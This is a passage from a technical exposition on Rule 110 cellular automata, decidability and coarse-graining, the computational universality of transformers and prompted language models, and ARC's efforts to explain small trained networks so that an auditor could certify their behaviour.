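| 1 | 01 or 10 |
| 0 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 |
| 0 | None |

The four possible pairs of cells give only 16 possible lists, so the program can work out every way of getting from one list to another. If some sequence of cells leads to the empty list, no row that contains this sequence has a predecessor. If no sequence does, every row has one.

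Juárez Martínez and colleagues call the complete chart of these lists a subset diagram. For Rule 110, it shows that 01010 is the shortest excluded block but not the only one. After 010, the only possible pair is 00, and reading more 0s doesn't change that. Reading 1 and then 0 leaves no possible pairs. So two lone 1s with only 0s between them, as in 010010 or 01000010, can never appear after the starting row.

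Rule 110 is not reversible, since a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s both turn into all 0s. To test any rule for reversibility, a program can build two rows side by side, adding only cells that keep the two rows' results the same. For an elementary rule, it needs to store only the last two cells of each row, so there are 16 combinations. If these combinations form a loop in which the two rows differ, two different rows have the same successor and the rule is not reversible. Only six of the 256 elementary rules pass, and each of them copies or inverts one of the three cells.

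These methods work because a program can scan a row from one end to the other with a small, fixed amount of memory, which it can't do on a plane. *Efficient Algorithms for Injectivity and Bounded Surjectivity of One-dimensional Nonlinear Cellular Automata* (2023) gives faster methods for one dimension and cites Jarkko Kari's result that both questions are undecidable in two dimensions.

According to Finkel, Sutner proved in 2009 that an algorithm can decide every first-order statement about the steps of a one-dimensional automaton. These statements are built from claims that one row turns into another in one step or that two rows are equal, using "and", "or", "not", "there is a row" and "for every row". Examples are "some row has no predecessor", "exactly five rows stay unchanged" and "there is a cycle of six rows".

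The rows that Rule 110 leaves unchanged are easy to work out by hand. A 0 with a 1 on its right becomes 1, so an unchanged row cannot contain 01. This leaves only rows of all 0s, rows of all 1s, and rows with 1s up to some point and 0s after it. The last two kinds contain 111, whose middle cell changes, so the only unchanged row is all 0s.

The general method uses Büchi automata, which are machines with finitely many internal states that read an infinite string of symbols. Such a machine accepts a string if it can pass through one of its accepting states infinitely often. The proof proceeds as follows:

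1. Fold each two-sided row at its centre, so that the cells n places to the left and right become a single symbol. The row is now a string with a beginning.
2. Build a machine that reads two rows together and accepts if the second is the successor of the first. It needs only a window three cells wide.
3. Combine machines to match the words of the statement. "And" requires a machine that accepts what two others both accept, "not" requires one that accepts the opposite, and "there is a row" requires one that guesses the row as it reads.
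4. Check whether the final machine accepts anything, which comes down to finding a loop through an accepting state in a finite diagram.

Finkel extended the result to statements about numbers of rows, such as "there are infinitely many cycles of 25 rows". *Stochastic Cellular Automata* (2013) emphasises that the method is uniform, meaning that a single algorithm takes the machines for any automaton together with any first-order statement and decides whether the statement is true. However, deciding long statements can be infeasible in practice, and in general no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time.

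A first-order statement also has to fix the number of steps in advance. It can express that row x turns into row y in ten steps by naming the nine rows in between, but it can't express that x eventually turns into y, because there is no limit on how many rows it would have to name. Finkel uses another result of Sutner's to show that the difficulty of deciding whether x eventually turns into y varies between automata, even for rows with only finitely many nonblank cells. For some automata an algorithm can decide it, for others it is as hard as the halting problem, and for others the difficulty lies in between.

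### Coarse-graining

An auditor might also learn more by ignoring detail. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, and Israeli and Goldenfeld tried something similar with the 256 elementary rules in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). Their coarse-graining method replaces each block of N cells with a single symbol and looks for a simpler automaton that predicts the symbols.

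They first run the rule for N steps on three neighbouring blocks to find the new middle block. Then they choose a map P that gives some different blocks the same symbol. The map works if the symbol of the new middle block always depends only on the symbols of the three old ones. In that case there is a coarse automaton, B, with

P(result of N steps on blocks x, y, z) = B(P(x), P(y), P(z)).

Running the original rule for N steps and then applying the map therefore gives the same result as applying the map and then running B for one step.

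Rule 146 is a good example, because its patterns look random. It gives 1 for 111, 100 and 001, and 0 for everything else. Israeli and Goldenfeld group the cells into blocks of three and write 1 for the block 111 and 0 for all others. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row, so three 1s in a row after three steps can come only from nine at the start. The coarse automaton is therefore rule 128, in which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. Large blocks of 1s shrink at a steady rate, which we can predict without following the irregular detail around them.

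The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, although the coarse automaton was not always simpler than the original. The other 16 are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right exchanged, 0 and 1 exchanged, or both. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later searched all the ways of turning one elementary rule into another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings but none for these 16 rules. Nobody knows whether the 16 need longer blocks or cannot be coarse-grained at all.

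For Rule 110, there were two kinds of result. The first merges blocks whose differences have no effect after N steps, whatever the neighbouring blocks are. In Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), the savings grow with the length of the block:

| Block length | Possible blocks | Reduction in the number of symbols | Share saved |
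|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 256 | 22 | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 182 | 17.8% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,131 | 27.6% |

These mergers lose nothing that matters in the long run, so the coarse automaton still has to carry out whatever computation the row contains, and the halting block is no easier to predict.

The second result turns Rule 110 into rule 0, which makes every cell 0 after one step. The map replaces each block of five cells with 1 if the block is 01010 and with 0 otherwise. Since 01010 never reappears, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step on. This restates the earlier guarantee and discards everything else about the run, including the gliders and the program. Israeli and Goldenfeld concede that one might call this example trivial.

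A certain block of 13 cells can appear during the first 12 steps of Rule 110 but never later. No starting row produces the block at step 13, and every later row is also 13 steps on from an earlier one, so the block is excluded permanently. In tests on thousands of randomly chosen rules, the share with at least one such excluded block approached 100% as the blocks got longer. Most rule tables therefore probably offer some permanent guarantee, though not necessarily one that an auditor needs.

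A 14-state automaton by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik is a more useful example. It is universal, but its construction leaves some entries of the rule table open. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that the cell keeps its value, then found a map from blocks of two cells to four symbols under which no symbol ever changes. An auditor could read the symbols off the starting row and know them at every later step, although the automaton can still carry out any computation in the detail the map leaves out. The map captures three kinds of lasting structure and misses the more complicated ones.

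Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that undecidability is a poor measure of complexity in physics, where people usually want only coarse information. An auditor cannot always choose the level of detail, because a coarse description helps only if it shows the unsafe behaviour. None of the coarse-grainings of Rule 110 that they report makes the halting block both visible and predictable.

### Can patterns in Rule 110 copy themselves?

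Some facts about the rule table remain unknown even though the table has only eight lines. Cotler and colleagues ask whether Rule 110 can support self-replicating patterns. At a minimum, they require a pattern of limited size that changes over time and produces ever more copies, each of which goes through the same changes. They conjecture that Rule 110 has such patterns, including some that can carry out any computation, but nobody has proved it.

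Universality alone does not guarantee self-replication. A program that prints its own text copies only a description, not the machinery that does the copying. Cotler and colleagues built a universal automaton that provably has no self-replicating patterns that copy their own machinery. Its rows can contain many Turing machine heads, which leave arrows on the cells they visit. A head halts when it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. Each head can compute on its own stretch of the row, but the heads cannot pass one another the information needed to spread a working pattern.

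Some one-dimensional automata contain self-replicating patterns, so Rule 110 would too if it could simulate every other one-dimensional automaton by translating each of its cells into a block of fixed length. It is also unknown whether Rule 110 can do this. Cook's construction does not show that it can, because it simulates one Turing machine in the middle of the row and not a whole row of interacting cells. Cotler and colleagues suspect that a modest extension of his construction would produce a self-replicating pattern.

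## What counts as the rules of a neural network

Every guarantee and limit for Rule 110 depends on a clear distinction between the rule table, which never changes, and the starting row, which holds the program. A neural network has no such obvious distinction, so an auditor has to decide which parts of the network correspond to each before applying these results.

### Weights, passes and contexts

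A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. It multiplies the numbers by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple function, such as replacing every negative number with 0. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings each position numbers from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

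The context is the sequence of tokens that a forward pass takes as input, and the context window is its maximum length. To generate text, software around the model picks a token, adds it to the context and starts another pass. Many models use this process to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### Rule 110 inside one transformer block

Gray (2026) proves in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* that a single transformer block can compute any three-cell rule exactly, including Rule 110. The cells form a ring of fixed width W, with +1 standing for a 1 and −1 for a 0. The block needs only 12 numbers per position, eight hidden units in the feed-forward part, and two attention heads, which each gather numbers from other positions.

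Two attention heads retrieve the values of each cell's neighbours. Each position includes the coordinates of a point on a circle, with the points evenly spaced. One head gives its highest score to the cell immediately to the left, and the other to the cell immediately to the right. Each head outputs a weighted average of all the cells on the ring, but the neighbour's weight is large enough to give the result the correct sign.

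The hidden units then look up the new value. Each unit stands for one line of the rule table. It adds up the three cells, after flipping the sign of each cell that is 0 in its line, and subtracts a threshold. If the cells are exactly +1 or −1 and the threshold is 2, the unit with the matching line gets 3 − 2 = 1. A unit whose line differs in one cell gets 1 − 2 = −1, and the rest get less. Negative results become 0, so only the matching unit stays active. Its output weight is positive if its line gives 1 and negative if its line gives 0.

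For Rule 110, the units for 110, 101, 011, 010 and 001 have positive output weights, and the other three have negative ones. Flipping the sign of the weight for 011 turns the network into Rule 102, the rule with a shortcut for computing later states directly.

Gray also shows that a stack of T blocks can compute T steps. The stack uses 2W + 6 numbers per position instead of 12, or 2,006 for a ring of 1,000 cells. Neither network is universal, because the ring is finite. A longer ring requires a different network in both cases, because the stack needs more numbers per position and the single block's heads need larger weights to distinguish points that lie closer together on the circle. The theorem concerns what transformers can compute, and Gray does not claim that training would find these weights.

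### A network trained on Rule 110

Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network to follow Rule 110, using random rows of 32 cells, each paired with the correct next row. The network applies the same weights at every position and takes in only nearby cells. After training, it predicted a single step without errors on test rows of up to 1,000 cells.

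At each step, the network scores each possible value of a cell and keeps only the value with the higher score, so small numerical errors disappear instead of adding up. From this and the perfect test results, Wei infers that the network makes no errors, however many steps it runs. Since Rule 110 is universal, Wei concludes that the network's design is universal too.

The conclusion about many steps is correct if the network is right about every possible row, but the tests covered only some rows. How much this matters depends on how many cells affect each prediction. If only three do, there are eight cases, and a random row of 1,000 cells contains each of them about 125 times, so the test effectively checks every case.

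If 21 cells affect each prediction, there are about two million possible patterns of those cells. Only 14 of these are stretches of plain ether, the background that fills most of Cook's starting rows. Random rows would rarely test the network on the patterns that matter most for universality.

An auditor could remove this doubt by confirming that each new cell depends on only three cells, that the same weights apply everywhere, and that the network gives the right value in all eight cases. These checks would prove that the network follows Rule 110 on every row for any number of steps. The guarantees that follow from the rule table, such as the one that 01010 never reappears, would then also hold for the network.

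The eight cases do not show what a particular starting row leads to. It is exactly as hard to determine whether the halting block 01101001101000 ever appears for the network as for the rule. A row of 1,000 cells has only finitely many states, so the eight cases alone do not make the network universal. The network also needs software that lengthens the row as the computation spreads, adding more of Cook's repeating sides.

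Checking seven of the eight lines would not be enough, because Rule 110 and Rule 102 differ in only one. Gray's training experiments show that a network can settle on the wrong rule in practice. Gray trained small transformers on Rule 150, in which a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, but withheld the output for one of the eight lines. Training still had an indirect signal, because a wrong guess for that line causes errors in later rows. With longer training on the lines that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs recovered the missing value. For two of the eight lines, some runs settled on a different rule instead.

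### Where to draw the line

In Gray's block, the arithmetic and the weights together determine the rule. The same arithmetic can run all 256 elementary rules, which differ only in the signs of eight output weights. An auditor who counted only the arithmetic as the rule table could know it perfectly and still be unable to tell Rule 110 from Rule 0, while an auditor who had only the weights would not know what they meant.

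For a language model, there are three reasonable ways to draw the line:

| Counted as the rule table | Counted as the starting row | What the rule table tells an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The arithmetic | The weights, prompt and stored text | Very little about a particular model, since many models share the same arithmetic |
| The arithmetic and the weights | The prompt, stored text, files and results from tools | How the next token depends on the context |
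| The arithmetic, the weights and the surrounding software | The prompt, files and results from tools | Also how the system manages its memory, and so whether that memory can grow |

Whether to treat a network's weights as rules depends on whether they stay fixed. A company that releases a model usually keeps its weights fixed while many people supply different prompts. An inspector who studies the weights would like a certificate that covers all those prompts, so the weights belong with the rule table. During training, the weights change at every step, so it makes more sense to treat them as part of the row and the training procedure as the rule.

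The proof that no auditor can always be right does not depend on this choice, because the auditor there has both the rule table and the starting row. The choice matters for certificates that cover a rule without specifying the starting row.

### One pass and many passes

A forward pass ends after a fixed number of operations, so it cannot be universal, and the halting problem does not arise. An auditor could in principle test every possible context. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of only 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full contexts, so testing them all is as hopeless as checking Rule 110 from every starting row.

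The fixed number of blocks also limits what one pass can compute. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) cites earlier proofs that transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems solvable by shallow circuits, which are networks of logic gates whose number of layers stays small as the input grows. These problems are all in NC, the class of problems with fast parallel solutions. Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, so unless P = NC, no such transformer can predict Rule 110 in one pass for every number of steps.

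Running the model in a loop removes the limit on steps, but the system also needs memory that can grow. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, describe a working system as a fixed transformer, a fixed method of picking tokens, and a context manager, which is the software that selects the tokens for each pass. They show that the context manager largely determines what the system can compute:

- Some context managers replace older text with a short summary when the window is full, as several coding tools do. The system's working memory then stays the same size however long the input is.
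- Others slide the window along the text, deleting a token at the front and adding one at the end. The memory is then proportional to the length of the input.
- If the context manager can run Python programs, the whole system is universal, whatever the transformer does.

With summaries or a sliding window of this kind, the system resembles Rule 110 on a ring. It has finitely many states for any given input, so if it picks tokens deterministically, it must eventually stop or repeat itself.

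Cui and colleagues object that many published proofs of universality show only that, for every input length, some transformer is large or precise enough to do the computation. A collection of ever larger transformers is not a single universal system. Gray's construction likewise gives a different network for each width of ring.

### Prompts as programs

In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) presented the result closest to Cook's theorem. They constructed by hand a single, fixed transformer that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. The program's instructions can move a head left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol under a head, or halt.

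The transformer carries out the program by writing a log of the instructions as it goes. At each step it works out from the log which instruction is current and which symbols are under the heads, without keeping a separate copy of the tapes. The input enters through the same log, as a series of made-up earlier steps that write it onto a tape. The system needs only 23 different tokens. If a Turing machine needs t steps for a computation, the transformer needs on the order of t log t.

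Here the weights correspond to the eight lines of Rule 110, and the prompt corresponds to the starting row. An auditor could understand every weight and still not know what the transformer will do with a given prompt. No algorithm can determine for every prompt whether the log ever ends, because that would solve the halting problem.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic and an unlimited context. It also uses "hard" attention, in which each head takes information only from the positions with the highest score. Real transformers use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved universality for softmax attention with a chain of thought, which had been an open problem. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026)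 points out that this proof involves an exponential slowdown, like the early proofs for Rule 110. The paper's own construction avoids the slowdown but needs a larger transformer for longer computations.

Each proof lets something grow without limit:

| Proof | What stays fixed | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | One transformer for every program | The context, with each step; the precision, with the logarithm of the input length plus the running time |
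| Li and Wang | The number of weights and their precision | The context window, with the memory that the computation needs |
| Jiang and colleagues | The number of weights | The context, exponentially with the running time; the precision, in proportion to the running time |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Almost nothing, though the precision hardly grows | The number and width of the blocks, with the logarithm of the limit on running time or memory |

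In their proof, Li and Wang treat the context window as a queue, like the tape of a cyclic tag system. Each pass drops the oldest token and adds a new one. The window therefore needs to be only about as long as the tape the Turing machine uses, however long the machine runs. They also prove the converse, that a transformer of fixed size cannot solve problems that need more memory than its window provides.

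Low precision limits a transformer less than one might expect. In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, a common 16-bit number format is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, far longer than any real one. Doubling the time limit adds only a roughly constant number of blocks. A finite transformer of this kind is not universal, but it can run any program that stays within a very large limit.

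Being able to express a computation is different from learning it. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the context became too long. Larger models performed better with long contexts, but raising numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

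### A language model as a universal computer

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini tried to show that a model already in public use, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, is computationally universal. They used a Lag system, a relative of the tag system. At each step, a Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, deletes the first one, and adds one or more symbols at the end. They converted a small universal Turing machine by Neary and Woods into a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.

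Their prompt contained all the rules. At each step, software added the next two symbols of the string to it, and the model had to return the symbols that the matching rule adds. After some experimentation, they found one prompt that produced the correct answer for all 2,027 rules. The model chose tokens without randomness, so it should always give the same answer for the same rule. Checking each rule once is therefore equivalent to checking the eight lines of Rule 110.

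The string must be able to grow without limit outside the context. Only 16 of the rules add two symbols, and the rest add one. Without those 16, the string would stay the same length, and the system would not be universal.

Schuurmans and colleagues conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro "is already a general purpose computer", but they also prove that a simple lookup table can replace the model. The model only has to find the right line in a list in the prompt, while the loop and the growing string provide the rest of the computer. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned in training. The system is also extremely slow. With a string of 100 symbols, moving the Turing machine's head one square to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model.

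Researchers have conjectured that almost every untrained language model with random weights is universal. If this is true, we cannot use universality to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, let alone a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Rule 110's rule table contains only eight bits, so almost everything about a run depends on the starting row. Qiu and colleagues' transformer is similar, because its weights only interpret the program in the prompt. In a trained language model, however, the weights hold much of the program. For example, a request to translate a letter contains neither a dictionary nor a grammar, so both must come from the weights. An auditor who understood the weights could therefore learn much more about the model's behaviour than they could learn about a run of Rule 110 from its rule table. But a large model has billions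 of weights, and an auditor could have a complete list of them without understanding what they do together.

Universality also concerns what a system can do from a suitable starting state, which may not be one that occurs in practice. Rule 110 runs whatever program is encoded in its row, but a trained model may refuse a request or make a mistake halfway through a long program. The comparison between Rule 110 and a trained model is strongest when an adversary can choose the prompt, because the auditor must then certify the model's behavior in the worst case.

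A transformer is harder to certify than Rule 110 in one respect. In Rule 110, a change can spread by at most one cell per step. In a transformer, attention can connect any two positions in the context within a single pass, so one unexpected token anywhere in the window can affect the next output.

Language models also usually pick tokens partly at random, and they may receive new input while they run. An auditor can treat the random numbers and later inputs as part of the starting row but will rarely know them in advance, whereas an auditor of Rule 110 has the whole row from the start.

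The closest match to Rule 110 is an agent (a language model in a loop with tools) that can write and run any kind of program and use its files as a growing memory. If that memory had no limit, the system would be universal by Cui and colleagues' argument, even if the model were very simple. A question such as "will this agent ever delete that file?" can then depend on whether some program halts.

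An agent usually writes many of its programs itself, whereas Rule 110 runs whatever program somebody has encoded in its starting row. The agent's weights influence which programs it writes, so they may limit it to programs that are easy to check. If an auditor could prove this from the weights, a certificate would have to cover a narrower class of cases. An auditor can't do the same with Rule 110, because its rule table doesn't restrict the starting row.

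## Small trained networks whose weights are all known

To prove anything about a model from its weights, an auditor has to work out what the weights do together. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, studies how hard this is on networks far smaller than any language model. *AlgZoo*, which ARC published in January 2026, describes a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and any other numbers set by training). Each network performs one simple task, and anyone can download all its parameters.

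The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put a lot of work into one with 432, but can explain only part of it.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent most of its time on networks that take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the correct answer is the third position.

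These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. A network's only memory is a short list of values, h, one for each of its d hidden neurons. The values all start at 0, and when a new number x arrives, the network replaces h with

ReLU(Ah + bx).

Here A holds the d × d weights that connect the neurons to one another, b holds one weight per neuron for the incoming number, and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer. For a sequence of n numbers, this makes d² + d + dn weights. ARC analysed three such networks, using random numbers from a bell curve centred on 0 as inputs:

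| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | About 99.99% | Full |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

### Error against compute, and surprise

ARC counts an explanation of a network as good if it predicts how well the network performs. The prediction must be deduced from the weights, which makes it a mechanistic estimate, rather than obtained by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, before looking at any weights, one might estimate that a network choosing between ten positions is right 10% of the time.

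One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. Sampling is hard to beat, since ten thousand random sequences are enough to measure the accuracy of the 432-parameter network to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always do at least as well as sampling. The comparison has to average over many networks, because an estimate for a single network might be right by luck.

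ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. The total is the surprise of the explanation itself (how many things in it just happened to work out) plus the surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) applies this to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

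| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, and the final gate joins them with OR | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The 23 bits come from checking the final gate and 22 matching details in the two halves. No further explanation is needed, because "this or its opposite" is always true.

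ARC considers a network fully understood if the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of selection used to find the network, for instance through training. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### An error rate deduced from ten weights

With only two numbers, x and then y, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led to a hand-built version that always finds it. Its two neurons, P and Q, receive the incoming number with weights +1 and −1 respectively. Each neuron also has a weight of −1 to itself and +1 to the other.

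If x is 3, the first step gives P = 3 and Q = 0. If x is −3, it gives P = 0 and Q = 3. In both cases Q − P equals −x, so the second step gives

P = ReLU(y − x) and Q = ReLU(x − y).

Only one of these can be positive. If P is positive, y is larger and the answer is the first position. If Q is positive, the answer is the second.

The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights are less neat. ARC first rescaled the neurons, without changing the outputs, to make the weights for the incoming number exactly +1 and −1. Each neuron's weight for itself then lies between −1 and 0, and its weight for the other neuron is at least 1, so P and Q can both be positive when x and y are close together.

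The possible pairs (x, y) fall into six regions, according to which neurons are positive at each step. Within each region, the score for the second position minus the score for the first is a₀x − a₁y, where a₀ and a₁ are positive constants. In four of the regions, the network is always right. In one of these, for example, x is positive, y is larger than x, and a₀ is smaller than a₁, so a₀x − a₁y is negative and the network picks the first position.

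The other two regions contain the pairs where x and y are nearly equal. There the network would be perfect if a₀ and a₁ were the same, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from x = y, and it is wrong for the pairs between the two lines. These pairs form two thin wedges, one on each side of the origin. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians, so together they cover about 1/2,048 of the 2π radians in a full circle. Pairs drawn from a bell curve are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured a rate very close to this.

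The estimate took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. It also shows that errors occur only when the two numbers differ by less than about 0.05%. Knowing this is more useful to an auditor than knowing the error rate, because it covers all of the infinitely many possible pairs.

Surprise accounting gives about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing the constants in the four easy regions, and 22 for the constants in the other two being nearly equal. ARC thinks training plausibly had to do about that much selection, so it considers the network fully understood.

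### Why 432 weights are harder

Going through the regions one by one soon becomes impossible. Two neurons and two steps allow 16 combinations of "positive" and "zero", of which six occur. Four neurons and three steps allow 4,096. Sixteen neurons and ten steps allow 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these can never occur, but the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between the weights. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and it again used what it had learned to build a better network by hand, which was 99.99% accurate. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is with the 10-parameter one.

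With 432 parameters, ARC instead looked for neurons whose values have a simple meaning. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost independent of the others, and their weights are close to +1, −1 or 0. Approximately, they follow these updates:

- New neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- New neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

On the sequence 3, 5, 4, neurons 2 and 4 go from (0, 0) to (0, 3), (3, 2) and (5, 0). Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is always the largest number so far, counting 0 as the starting value.

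Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. These "leave-one-out" maximums help identify the second-largest number. In the sequence 3, 5, 4, leaving out 5 lowers the maximum to 4, while leaving out 3 or 4 changes nothing, so 5 is the largest number and 4 the second-largest. ARC built a 22-neuron network that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time.

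The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be doing exactly the same thing. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to parts of its hand-built version or worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up, so what it knows about the five neurons doesn't yield a good estimate of the accuracy.

ARC posted a public challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Two outside researchers have since described more of the network. One found that a simple formula based on the two largest numbers so far, and on how long ago the largest appeared, closely fits the values of four neurons. The other found that the neurons' values follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the spiral's angle into a position. Setting every number except the two largest to zero raises the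 accuracy to 100%, and removing almost any neuron greatly lowers it. These advances rest largely on observing the network as it runs. A mechanistic estimate would have to derive the same correlations from the weights.

The difficulty is that no short explanation of the network is known, not that its behavior is undecidable. The network always stops after ten steps, which take fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so anyone can compute its answer for any sequence. The row of Rule 110 that tests Goldbach's conjecture presents the opposite problem, since it can be explained in one sentence but nobody knows the outcome. No theorem rules out a short explanation of the 432-parameter network. It may have one that ARC has not found, or its accuracy may depend partly on coincidences among the weights that no explanation could compress.

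Sampling already measures accuracy well, but it can miss rare failures, which are ARC's practical reason for wanting a mechanistic estimate. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. An estimate from the weights could in principle detect it, just as the analysis of the 10-parameter network located errors too rare to find in a few thousand runs.

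### How hard it is to find a circuit

Many researchers who study the insides of networks ask a narrower question than ARC does. They look for a circuit, a set of neurons that produces a particular behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how much computation different versions of this search require in networks made of feed-forward layers, which transformers also contain.

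Suppose one wants a circuit of at most 20 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a certain input when all the other neurons are removed. Checking a proposed circuit takes a single run, but finding one is NP-complete. A fast method for finding one would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check, so no such method exists if P ≠ NP. The search is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because then even checking a proposed circuit is hard.

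| What one wants to find out | For one given input or a fixed set of inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that is enough by itself | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete, under standard assumptions |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as NP-complete | At least as hard as NP-complete |
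| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Fast | Unknown |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, plus one neuron it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |

The hard searches remain hard even when the network has few layers. Accepting an approximate answer, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one, does not generally help either.

The last search in the table is easy because one can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that remained just before its removal. For a network of 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs if the output changes at some point, even though there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing useful.

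Adolfi and colleagues note that a well-known algorithm for discovering circuits works in much the same way, removing one component at a time if the effect is small. They argue that this explains its mixed record. The algorithm often finds something interesting, but its circuits can be larger than necessary and can fail to match the network on inputs outside the test data. An auditor who relied on such a circuit could therefore be wrong about new inputs even after being right about every tested one.

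These results are about the worst case, so they leave open whether trained networks are hard to analyse in practice. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. Several of the hard searches can also be translated into SAT, a standard logic problem that programs often solve quickly even though it too is NP-complete.

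ARC's 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, which form only 65,536 possible sets, and a laptop could try them all on a given sequence almost instantly. NP-completeness therefore does not stop ARC from finding which neurons matter, but knowing that would still not explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

A proof would give an auditor more than an estimate would. With support from ARC, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on a simple task and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy in several ways. The task, as described in Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), is to output the largest of k whole numbers between 1 and n.

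The most direct way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but if k is 4 and n is 64, there are already 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but the bound is uninformative.

Understanding the mechanism makes other proofs possible. Suppose a network works by attending most to the largest number and then copying it. A proof could bound how much attention the smaller numbers can draw away and how far they can shift the output, instead of trying every sequence. If the proof only had to consider three numbers at a time, it would have 64³ cases, or about 262,000. The proof that 01010 never reappears in Rule 110 is short for a similar reason. It uses the structure of the rule table to cover every row at once.

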